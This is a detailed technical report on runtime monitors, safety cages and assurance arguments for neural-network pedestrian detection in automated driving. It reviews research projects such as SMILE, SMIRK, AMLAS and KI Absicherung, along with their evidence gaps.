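In July 2017, Englund, Borg and Duran described the plan in *SMILE*, the project's public report. They argued that developers cannot prevent every malfunction in advance, because the system is too complex and traffic too unpredictable. The car therefore needs protection while it is driving.

In the pedestrian braking system, the cage would calculate how far each camera image departs from the images the network learned from. If the departure is small, the network is in its safe region of operation and the car uses its output. If it is large, the network is in an invalid region, where its output could lead to a dangerous situation, so the cage rejects the output and starts a safe action. One such action is graceful degradation, in which deterministic algorithms take over with reduced function. A second project built the monitoring, and SMILE left the design of the safe action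 to a third.

The long-term goal was ASIL decomposition. Developers would build the network under ordinary quality management and the cage as a functionally redundant counterpart to the control system. They would keep the cage simple and deterministic, and verify it by conventional methods or even by mathematical proof. The cage would also collect the images on which the network was least certain, which developers could use for further training.

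The plan uses one name for two different components. One is a redundant control system, which must itself produce a safe output, such as a braking request when someone is in the way. The other is an anomaly detector, which only flags images that look unusual. ASIL decomposition requires the redundant system, but the projects that followed mostly built anomaly detectors.

SMILE II ran from October 2017 to September 2019 and produced safety cages and two demonstrators. Vinnova's *SMILE II*, a summary that project members wrote for the Swedish innovation agency, says the demonstrators ran on a PC and needed more work before they could run on car hardware. It also says Volvo considered the approach promising for a still unsolved problem. The next project built a cage into the SMIRK braking system by March 2022, according to Vinnova's *SMILE III*. Neither summary mentions a completed ASIL decomposition.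 RISE's *SMILE IV* describes a 39-month continuation that applies the architecture to two small autonomous vehicles, with Volvo Group as a partner.

### Splitting the braking requirement

The two safety goals of the pedestrian example give very different results when engineers try to split them.

This architecture works well for preventing unwanted braking. For example, a radar-based monitor can block every request for hard braking unless the radar detects an object ahead that the car is approaching. If the network reports a pedestrian on an empty motorway, the monitor blocks the request. The monitor doesn't have to recognize pedestrians, so engineers can specify it completely and develop it to ASIL C while the network stays at QM.

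To prevent missed braking, a monitor that carries ASIL C would have to detect the pedestrian that the neural network overlooked. If conventional software could do this, the car would not need the network for safety. If the monitor needs a second neural network, that network has to meet ASIL C, which is the problem the monitor was meant to avoid.

The safe reaction also depends on the hazard. Switching off active braking and warning the driver prevents unwanted braking. If the system has missed a pedestrian, however, the car is already not braking, so only the warning can help, and only if the driver still has time to act. Otherwise the monitor has to apply the brakes, which causes unwanted braking if the monitor is wrong.

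To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that every detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 0.1 per cent of empty scenes, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes in which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two detectors must agree | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| Either of two detectors is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% |
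| At least two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

A monitor that can veto braking therefore nearly doubles the misses, while one that can brake by itself nearly doubles the false alarms. The cage that Borg and colleagues designed for SMIRK has a veto. It rejects detections that look unfamiliar, and a rejected object stays rejected. This guards against braking for something that is not a pedestrian, but it risks ignoring a real person who looks unusual.

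The importance of false alarms is disputed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats missed objects as the main safety concern, because needless braking causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. But many drivers follow too closely, and the example's hazard analysis assumed a car close behind. It rated unwanted braking ASIL C, the same as missed braking. A monitor that often brakes needlessly would therefore meet the safety goal for missed braking by violating the one for unwanted braking.

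### Detecting unfamiliar images

A neural network gives an answer even when it has no basis for one. Fraunhofer IKS's *Playing it safe with machine learning* illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs, which divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog" even when shown an elephant. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs. The SMILE researchers called a component that does this a supervisor.

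In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues proposed common tests for supervisors. One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a supervisor gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The first supervisor used the network's own confidence to detect unfamiliar images. The network was trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the unfamiliar images came from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. The supervisor reached an AUROC of 0.857, but with a threshold that rejected 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, it caught only 28 per cent of those from Tiny ImageNet.

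The second supervisor was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its training images and can estimate how likely a new image is under that description. It learned from about 7,600 simulated images of a sunny motorway. The researchers tested it on motorway scenes with added fog and on city streets, and it separated both perfectly from sunny motorways. These were easy tests, because fog changes almost the whole image, whereas a pedestrian in dark clothes changes only a small part of it.

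Because the autoencoder is itself a neural network, the researchers called the arrangement a "catch-22" and asked whether supervising deep learning with deep learning improves safety. They still recommended exploring it, since redundancy is a common safety technique. But this supervisor is not the simple, deterministic component that the decomposition plan assumed.

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) compared three supervisors on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of Tiny ImageNet images, the supervisors also rejected between 46 and 72 per cent of the familiar CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets share some classes, which makes this comparison unusually hard. Results on other data varied widely. To catch 95 per cent of random noise, one network–supervisor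 pair rejected 0.5 per cent of the familiar images, while another had to reject almost all the familiar images.

Small changes in the network also affected the supervisor's performance. Among versions of a network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the supervisor's AUROC varied by as much as 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 20 per cent on pictures of house numbers. A supplier that retrains a network would therefore have to verify the supervisor again, even if the network's accuracy had not changed. This weakens one advantage of the architecture, which was meant to let the QM element change while the safety argument relied on a stable monitor.

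Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) provided more relevant evidence by testing a supervisor on images of real roads in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images mostly from German cities. For each pixel, the supervisor measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the network's output and its typical correct outputs for that class, adjusted for how much those outputs normally vary. It discarded pixels whose distance was too large.

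The researchers assumed two requirements. The risk, defined as one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, could not exceed 15 per cent, and at least half of the pixels had to remain.

| Test images | Pixels left at 15% risk, range over three networks |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, images not used in training | 98 to 99% |
| KITTI-360 validation images, Karlsruhe | 46 to 93% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 0.01 to 43% |
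| BDD100K, United States | 0.06 to 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.01 to 0.16% |

On American roads, the supervisor could keep the risk within the limit only by discarding more than 99 per cent of the networks' predictions. Differences in cameras and labelling rules explain part of the drop. But the figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds separately for each image, which a car could not do. They also point out that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk. If the supervisor discards the pixels that show a child, the car still has to slow down because the child is still there.

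Later methods use vision foundation models, large networks that learn general visual features from broad image collections. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four of them on 12 data sets and found that they identified unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods. When the researchers removed the flagged images, a separate perception network made fewer errors on the rest. However, these monitors are even less like the small component that engineers could check line by line. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review such techniques as support for an assurance argument at several stages of development, which is a more modest role than carrying the ASIL for braking.

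### Detecting missed objects

Networks also miss people in familiar scenes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether out-of-distribution methods, which flag unfamiliar inputs, can detect such misses. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO collection and used three standard methods to identify the images in which it had overlooked a person. The methods reached AUROCs of 0.525 to 0.543, barely better than guessing (0.5).

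Their own monitor learned directly from the detector's past failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those that the foundation model DINO extracts from the same image, and treats a mismatch as a warning. Its AUROC was 0.929. The detector alone found 64.3 per cent of the people in the images. With the monitor's threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

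This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed more than 15 per cent of the people in images that the monitor passed as safe. In rain, snow and fog the gain was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The paper's conclusion also gives a figure of about 85 per cent for unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results average 34.2 per cent across six such kinds, including cartoons and tattoos. DINO alone has 86 million parameters, and running it beside the detector takes significant extra computing time.

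In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor on recorded driving. It analyses the internal activity of CenterPoint, a network that detects objects using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor uses several successive frames because a failure often develops gradually as one object hides another. The test set contained 6,019 frames from nuScenes. In 918 of them, CenterPoint had missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

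Using several frames raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. The number of false alarms depends on how many of the misses the monitor has to catch:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames that trigger a false alarm | False alarms in the test set, about |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,220 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 2,560 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 3,270 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 3,870 |

The frames are half a second apart, so the test set covers about 50 minutes. Even a setting that misses half of the failures raises roughly 24 false alarms a minute, although neighbouring alarms may belong to one episode. When set to detect 99 per cent of failures, every version of the monitor flagged more than 90 per cent of good frames. A car could not brake hard on every alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor can supplement other evidence but cannot serve as a safety mechanism alone.

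### Rules that follow pedestrians over time

The monitor closest to SMILE's original description uses no neural network. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a requirement in a formal language for signals that change over time and generated a monitor from it automatically. The requirement is that once the detector has classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent as much processor time as the detector.

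In 100 ordinary runs in the driving simulator CARLA, the monitor raised no false alarms, so the true rate is at most 3.6 per cent per run, with 95 per cent confidence. In 100 difficult runs with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

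The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, but with so few failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79 per cent. Yang and Wang also counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the test largely measured whether the monitor applied its own rule correctly. The rule covers only objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so the monitor cannot catch the detector's failure to report someone who steps out from behind a van.

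Both missed failures occurred because the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that an actual pedestrian must not be labelled "statue". Software can check this rule in a simulator by looking up what the object is, but a monitor on the road would first have to recognise the pedestrian, which is the task it was supposed to avoid.

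A warning also has to lead to action in time. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in closed-loop driving, where the car's reactions change what happens next. In one encounter with a pedestrian in the lane, a monitor of the network's uncertainty raised a warning, but it did not last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger a response, and the car hit the pedestrian. Waiting for several warnings suppresses false alarms but delays the response. The car avoided the collision with either a rule for safe distances or a controller that plans around obstacles.

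In another encounter, with animals crossing the road, the distance rule requested braking, but the planning software selected the network's plan instead and the car hit the animals. A monitor that is assigned the ASIL therefore needs the authority to override the network. Two encounters are too few to rank the monitors, but they show that detection rates measured on recorded images don't cover the whole problem.

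### The size of the evidence gap

A camera that takes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. If a pedestrian is always in view and the network misses 1 per cent of frames, it makes 720 misses an hour. These would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, because each lasts a twentieth of a second, but if they were consecutive, the network would fail to detect a pedestrian for 36 seconds.

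Tracking over time works well against scattered errors. If misses were independent, the probability of 12 in a row would be 0.01¹², or 10⁻²⁴. Yet the detector in the glare scenario did miss 12 frames in a row, because the glare affected all of them. Errors cluster because their causes persist, so multiplying single-frame error rates can make a tracker look far safer than it is.

Developers could avoid assumptions about clustering by counting dangerous failures per hour of driving instead. The ASIL D target for random hardware failures, fewer than 10⁻⁸ an hour, serves here only as a yardstick, because ISO 26262 does not apply it to a network that fails to recognise someone. If the failure rate is λ, the probability of driving *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, developers need this probability to be at most 0.05:

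*T* ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

The target would require about 300 million hours of driving without a dangerous failure, which is about 34,000 years for one car or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving nonstop. A target ten times looser would still require 30 million hours, and the testing might have to start again if the network were retrained.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show how far redundancy could reduce the amount of testing. If two channels fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, both fail in the same hour at a rate of only 10⁻⁸. Showing this takes about 37,000 hours of testing per channel, including a correction for making two claims at once. The total falls by a factor of about 4,000, to an amount a large company could manage.

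### Shared causes of failure

The saving depends on independence, so Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on the same task with separate data, different architectures and different starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always fail together. If each detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians and the correlation is ρ, both miss the same person with probability

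*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, about 0.6 per cent of pedestrians are missed by both detectors at once, 60 times the figure for independent detectors. The condition is far stricter at the failure rates needed for the yardstick. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the rate of joint failure, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 6,000 times the rate for independent channels.

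The experiments used handwritten characters and other small images, so 0.6 is not an estimate for cars. They also tested ways to reduce the correlation. Special training could bring it to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still left them far from independent.

A monitor that uses the same camera as the network is especially vulnerable to failures that affect both. If mud covers the lens, neither can detect a pedestrian. An input monitor may at least detect that the image is unusable, but it cannot recover the missing information. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* therefore recommends separate sensing channels, for example one that can drive safely on cameras and another on radar and lidar, instead of combining all the data into one channel.

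*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 for the individual sensors and about 1.1 in 100,000 for the voting system. To show the same miss rate by testing only the complete system, developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss, 100 times as many.

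Werling and colleagues state that this first calculation assumes independent failures, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. The assumption is more plausible for a camera and a radar than for two networks that share a camera, since low sun blinds the camera but not the radar. It can still be wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that affect several channels or arise before their data are combined. A delay can combine readings from different moments, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears to be working normally. A dependent failure analysis under ISO 26262 can identify shared power supplies, clocks and software, but it has no comparable list of the kinds of people that both a camera network and a lidar network tend to miss.

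### Functions that suit the architecture

Werling and colleagues describe lane keeping as a case in which the split works. A system that turned the wheel with extreme force would be uncontrollable even for a driver with both hands on it, so preventing this requires an ASIL D mechanism. A limiter that caps the steering force is enough, and it needs no complex perception. The car can still drift out of its lane, but the driver can correct that, so the remaining function usually receives QM. Engineers can then set a target such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and use field tests to show that the system meets it.

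Limits on how hard and how long the car brakes work the same way. So does the radar check against braking on an empty road, provided it does not also block braking for too many pedestrians. Companies could share reference concepts for such monitors fairly easily, because the limits depend on the vehicle and its driver, not on the network's training.

The lane-keeping example depends on the driver. Werling and colleagues developed their framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They report that the separation no longer works at Level 3 and above, because the system cannot rely on the driver to catch the remaining errors. All components that detect a dangerous situation must then meet demanding safety requirements, and perception becomes part of the safety mechanism.

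Restricting the operating conditions can make the monitor's task easier. A slow delivery vehicle on a closed site can stop for any obstacle with little danger from traffic behind, so its monitor can use distance sensors without distinguishing a pedestrian from a cardboard box. At 50 km/h on a city street, the same rule would cause needless emergency stops, and a monitor that avoided them would have to recognise people about as well as the network does. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave the network at QM and base the safety case for missed pedestrians at such speeds on a simple monitor. It has to show how well the network itself finds people and under which conditions it fails.

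## Shared lists of neural network weaknesses and published safety cases, 2020 to 2026

When a car relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians, the network's developers need to know which weaknesses to look for and what evidence an assessor should accept. Since 2020, engineers at Bosch, Volkswagen and several research institutes have tried to answer both questions in a form other companies can use. Companies would share a list of weaknesses and a form of safety argument, but each would still train and test its own network.

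### From nine safety concerns to fourteen

Much of this work builds on a list from Bosch. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) named nine "safety concerns" about DNNs that interpret sensor data. A safety concern is an underlying problem that either causes a functional insufficiency or makes the network hard to assess.

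A car might drive past a stop sign because the pattern on a sticker confuses its neural network. In SOTIF terms, the sticker is the triggering condition. The safety concern is the network's brittleness, meaning that small changes to an image can completely change its output. Another network might miss the same sign because its training images contained no sign of that type. Adding pictures of such signs would help in that case but might not protect against the sticker, so developers who record only the missed sign do not know what to fix.

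*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) revised the list after discussions with other experts. It kept six concerns almost unchanged and split the broadest, that development data may not resemble the real world, into four. It added only two new concerns, the side effects of choices in model building and the gap between what developers intend and what they get.

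| Category | Concern | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability | Nobody can describe every relevant detail of the operational design domain |
| | Insufficient coverage | A finite set of images leaves out parts of that domain |
| | Shift over time | The world changes after training, as when electric scooters appeared |
| Data | Leakage | Test images resemble training images or influence development, so results look too good |
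| | Poor labels | Wrong labels teach the network errors and distort its test results |
| | Data biases | The network works less well for under-represented people, such as wheelchair users |
| | Domain mismatch | Development images come from a different camera, region or simulator than the car's own images |
| Network | Model-building choices | A loss function or architecture has side effects that nobody notices |
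| | Unreliable uncertainty | The network's confidence does not match how often it is right |
| | Brittleness | A small change in the image causes a large change in the output |
| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot trace why the network gave an output |
| Evaluation | Misalignment | What developers intend, what they specify and what training produces all differ |
| | Safety-agnostic metrics | Average scores treat harmless and dangerous errors alike |
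| | Rare cases | Nobody knows how the network handles situations that the test data barely contain |

The concerns about the open world and about evaluation apply to any perception component, including a conventionally programmed one. The other eight are specific to deep learning. Competitors can share the list fairly easily because they can discuss a weakness such as brittleness without revealing their networks. Remedies are harder to share because each company has to test them on its own system. Bosch engineers wrote both versions, so the similarity between them is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

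### Following two concerns to the evidence

Willers and colleagues matched their nine concerns with ten ways of reducing them. One of the concerns, leakage, has one remedy and is fairly easy to deal with. Neighbouring frames in video from test cars are almost identical, so if developers split the frames at random between training and testing, they test the network on scenes it has practically seen before. They can also cause leakage by training until the network reaches its target on the test set, because that uses the test set to choose the model.

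The remedy is a set of rules for dividing the data. Developers keep each video sequence in one set, record the test images on different days and in different places from the training images, and withhold the final test set from the people who train the network. Cityscapes, for example, assigns each city to only one of its subsets. The evidence is the rules, a log of which set each recording went into, and a review of both. An assessor can check most of this from the records.

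Safety-agnostic metrics are a harder problem. A standard metric counts a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front of the car, even though detecting the distant one doesn't matter at 30 km/h. Standard metrics also treat scattered and consecutive misses alike, although tracking software can compensate only for the scattered ones.

Developers can define a better metric that counts only people the car might hit and gives more weight to consecutive misses, then use the network's result on it as evidence. But someone still has to decide which distances matter, how many consecutive misses are too many and how often they may occur. Willers and colleagues write that nobody can derive such thresholds analytically in many cases, and that it remains an open question when a concern is "sufficiently mitigated". They wanted standards bodies to collect experience and set the thresholds.

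This had not happened five years later, when *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) still recommended unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which drew on the safety concerns but does not specify how companies should verify and quantify its requirements.

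### Building an assurance argument with AMLAS

To show that a system is safe, developers need an assurance argument, which a list of concerns does not provide. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build this argument. It uses a diagram notation in which a broad claim at the top splits into narrower claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence. The diagram also records the context and assumptions of each claim.

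| Stage | Work | Main outputs besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assign system safety requirements to the component that contains the network | Allocated requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements for the network | Performance and robustness requirements, validation results |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements, three data sets, generation log, validation results |
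| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | Model, development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in training | Verification log and results |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole | Log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results |

In one example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Developers cannot test a network directly against "correct position", so stage 2 specifies that no box the network draws may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The network must also reach a detection accuracy of at least 0.93 and work for any pose and across a defined range of lighting. Stage 3 turns the lighting requirement into an instruction to collect images in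 sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on country roads and under street lamps.

In this structure, the safety concerns are reasons to doubt particular claims. For instance, the claim that verification results predict performance on the road is false if verification data leaked into the training set or came from a different camera than the car's. Developers therefore have to support the claim with evidence about how they collected and divided the images.

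AMLAS assumes that the requirements assigned to the component are correct, and it takes the acceptable level of risk from outside sources such as regulators or domain experts. *The Missing Link* points out that this leaves no argument connecting the system-level requirements in safety cases for whole vehicles to the component-level requirements in safety cases for networks. Without that argument, a developer could prove that a detector has an accuracy of 0.93 and still not know whether the car brakes safely. The paper proposes a template for the argument.

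Arguments can also have internal gaps. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) examined a single weakness (badly placed boxes around pedestrians) and a single countermeasure (a cautious correction step after the detector). When they tried to prove their argument in formal logic, they found that it needed claims they had not written down. If an argument this narrow had missing steps, reviewers who only read the diagrams could easily overlook some in a complete safety case.

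### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues' AMLAS assessment of SMIRK, a simulated braking system, is an example of a complete safety case. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. A safety cage then checks for anything unusual before the car brakes.

SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

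The hazard analysis found that missing a pedestrian is more severe than braking unnecessarily, but easier to control because the driver can still brake. This may help explain why the requirements allow the network to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres but only one false detection per 1,000 images. The required accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres comes from AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues included it only as an illustration. Borg and colleagues report that they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and system tests. Those tests can show that the simulated car brakes in time with such a detector, but not that 93 per cent is acceptable on a public road.

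To create the data, the team moved eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and position. It ran another 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. To reduce leakage, the team gave each data set its own figures. The development data had three, the internal test data had two, and the verification data had a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification tests on 208,884 images.

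| Requirement | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row shows that the network with its safety cage fails one of SMIRK's requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met them all. The specification allows the network to miss more than one image in five in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the results section compares the figure of 2.3 per cent with a limit of 3 per cent.

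The cage was necessary because the network alone produced too many false detections. The cage rejected all the cubes and pyramids, and most of the remaining detections counted as false were distant children whose boxes fitted badly. However, the cage also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, misses rose from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The development data contained no construction worker, so the cage apparently treated unfamiliar clothing as an anomaly.

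All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three figures appear there about equally often, as they do in the data as a whole, SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9 per cent of those images. This exceeds the 7 per cent limit, although the average of 3.2 per cent is well below it. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The average therefore hides a dangerous weakness, which readers can find because Borg and colleagues published separate results for men, women and children.

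The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car started braking at the earliest possible moment in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car hit her at almost its initial speed of 58 km/h. Both tests counted as passed because the car was only required to start braking. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes, the car never braked.

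Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network was never exposed to the variety of objects on a real roadside. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, which may have affected the system tests. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but the data and deployment stages to change the most. They leave open how the safety case would change if it covered several driver-assistance systems together.

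The team also had trouble with liability. Its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system, and the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. Companies that hesitate to sign a safety case for a simulated car may be even less willing to publish one for a product.

### What KI Absicherung left unresolved

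Volkswagen led the German research project KI Absicherung ("AI safeguarding"), in which a large group of companies and institutes tried to build such arguments. The project aimed to make the safety of AI functions for highly automated driving verifiable and chose pedestrian detection as its test case (KI Absicherung, 2021). Abrecht and colleagues report that it used the safety concerns to structure its argument and develop countermeasures.

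*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) outlines the method, which connects safety goals and risk analysis with the specification, the data, the training, and the measures and metrics for the finished network. For example, developers who worry about brittleness in fog might train the network on foggy images. They would choose a metric, such as the share of pedestrians the network stops detecting when fog is added to a clear scene, and compare the results before and after the extra training. The comparison would become evidence for the claim that the network works in fog.

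The project ended in June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* states that it had "created an industry consensus for a methodological approach" to evidence-based safety arguments. The project also developed validation and test methods. Agreement on a method lets suppliers and carmakers exchange evidence in a form both understand, but it does not settle how much performance in fog must improve.

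Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) point out that newer safety standards require quantitative acceptance criteria as well as qualitative ones, which raises the question of what evidence can support them. This question is harder to answer for the project's test case, which Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes as detecting pedestrians in single frames from a camera or lidar. A braking system works with sequences of frames, so even an excellent single-frame result doesn't show whether the car fails to detect a pedestrian for a second at a time.

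Fraunhofer researchers have continued the work in another project, again with a pedestrian detector. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes three use cases of increasing complexity and lists remaining difficulties, including the limited traceability of a network's decisions and the link to established safety standards. Safety researchers in this literature have studied pedestrian detection more closely than any other function, and they are still developing the safety argument for it.

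### When the network outputs a path

Most of this evidence depends on a network that outputs boxes or labels, which testers can compare with the correct answer. An end-to-end driving model, which Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 not to encourage, instead outputs a trajectory (the path the car should follow over the next few seconds) or commands for steering and braking. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of end-to-end model. A monolithic model is a single network from sensors to controls. A modular model has separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, but developers train the parts together.

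Developers can train such a model to imitate human drivers. The label is then the path the driver took, and a simple measure of error is the average distance between the planned positions *p̂ₜ* and the driven positions *pₜ* at *T* moments:

D = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂ₜ* − *pₜ*‖

Suppose a driver passed a pedestrian with one metre to spare. A plan that runs 1.2 metres closer to the pedestrian ends in a collision, while a plan that runs two metres further away may be safer than the driver's own path. The collision still gets the better score, because its error is 1.2 metres rather than two. This makes the concern about safety-agnostic metrics more serious. It also makes the concern about labels more serious, because a recorded path is only one of many acceptable answers.

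Abrecht and colleagues restricted their list to perception networks without feedback loops and noted that end-to-end systems raise additional challenges. One is that the car's steering affects what its camera records next. A small error can take the car into a position that is rare in recordings of human driving, where the network is more likely to make another error. Tests on stored images can't show how errors build up this way, so developers need simulations or road tests in which the model controls the car.

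No data set covers every road, leakage still inflates results, and a network with more tasks is still no easier to understand. Kou and colleagues found data problems when they analysed a modular end-to-end system for motorway driving. They used a method that looks for unsafe control actions in driving, such as braking too late, and extended it to cover development. For example, they treat the design of training scenes as an action that can be unsafe, because incomplete scenes bias the training data. They argue that traditional methods such as fault trees miss such hazards because those methods assume that a component has failed.

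The modular design keeps perception and planning as separate parts, so the analysis can examine each one. A monolithic model has no comparable parts to examine. Even in a modular model, a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the planning part used it. Evidence from a perception test therefore supports a weaker claim than it does in a conventional system, where engineers programmed the braking decision and can check how it uses the box.

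There is little public evidence for the complete path. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it consists mostly of benchmark scores, and formal verification is much less developed. Practical systems will probably need runtime mechanisms that check or constrain the learned planner, according to the same survey. Like the monitors for conventional systems, these mechanisms would still need a reliable detector to reject a planned path that leads into a pedestrian.

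Some developers also train driving models by reinforcement learning, which required changes to AMLAS. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents an adapted version and applies it to a simulated delivery vehicle. In AMLAS, developers specify and collect the data in stage 3 and train the model in stage 4. In reinforcement learning, the reward they write for training influences which situations the vehicle explores and therefore the data it collects. The paper leaves this overlap between the stages to future work.

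Vision-language-action models are end-to-end driving models that take in camera images and written or spoken instructions, and output driving actions with an explanation in words. The hazards from the pedestrian example remain. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may invent objects or misread traffic, which can lead to needless braking or missed pedestrians.

Researchers have started to collect new kinds of evidence for safety cases. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 5,043 questions about safety-related judgement and uses a language model to help grade the answers. Good answers are weak evidence of safe driving, since a model could describe a hazard correctly and still brake too late. The grader can also make mistakes, so a safety case that used these scores would need evidence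 that the grader is accurate.

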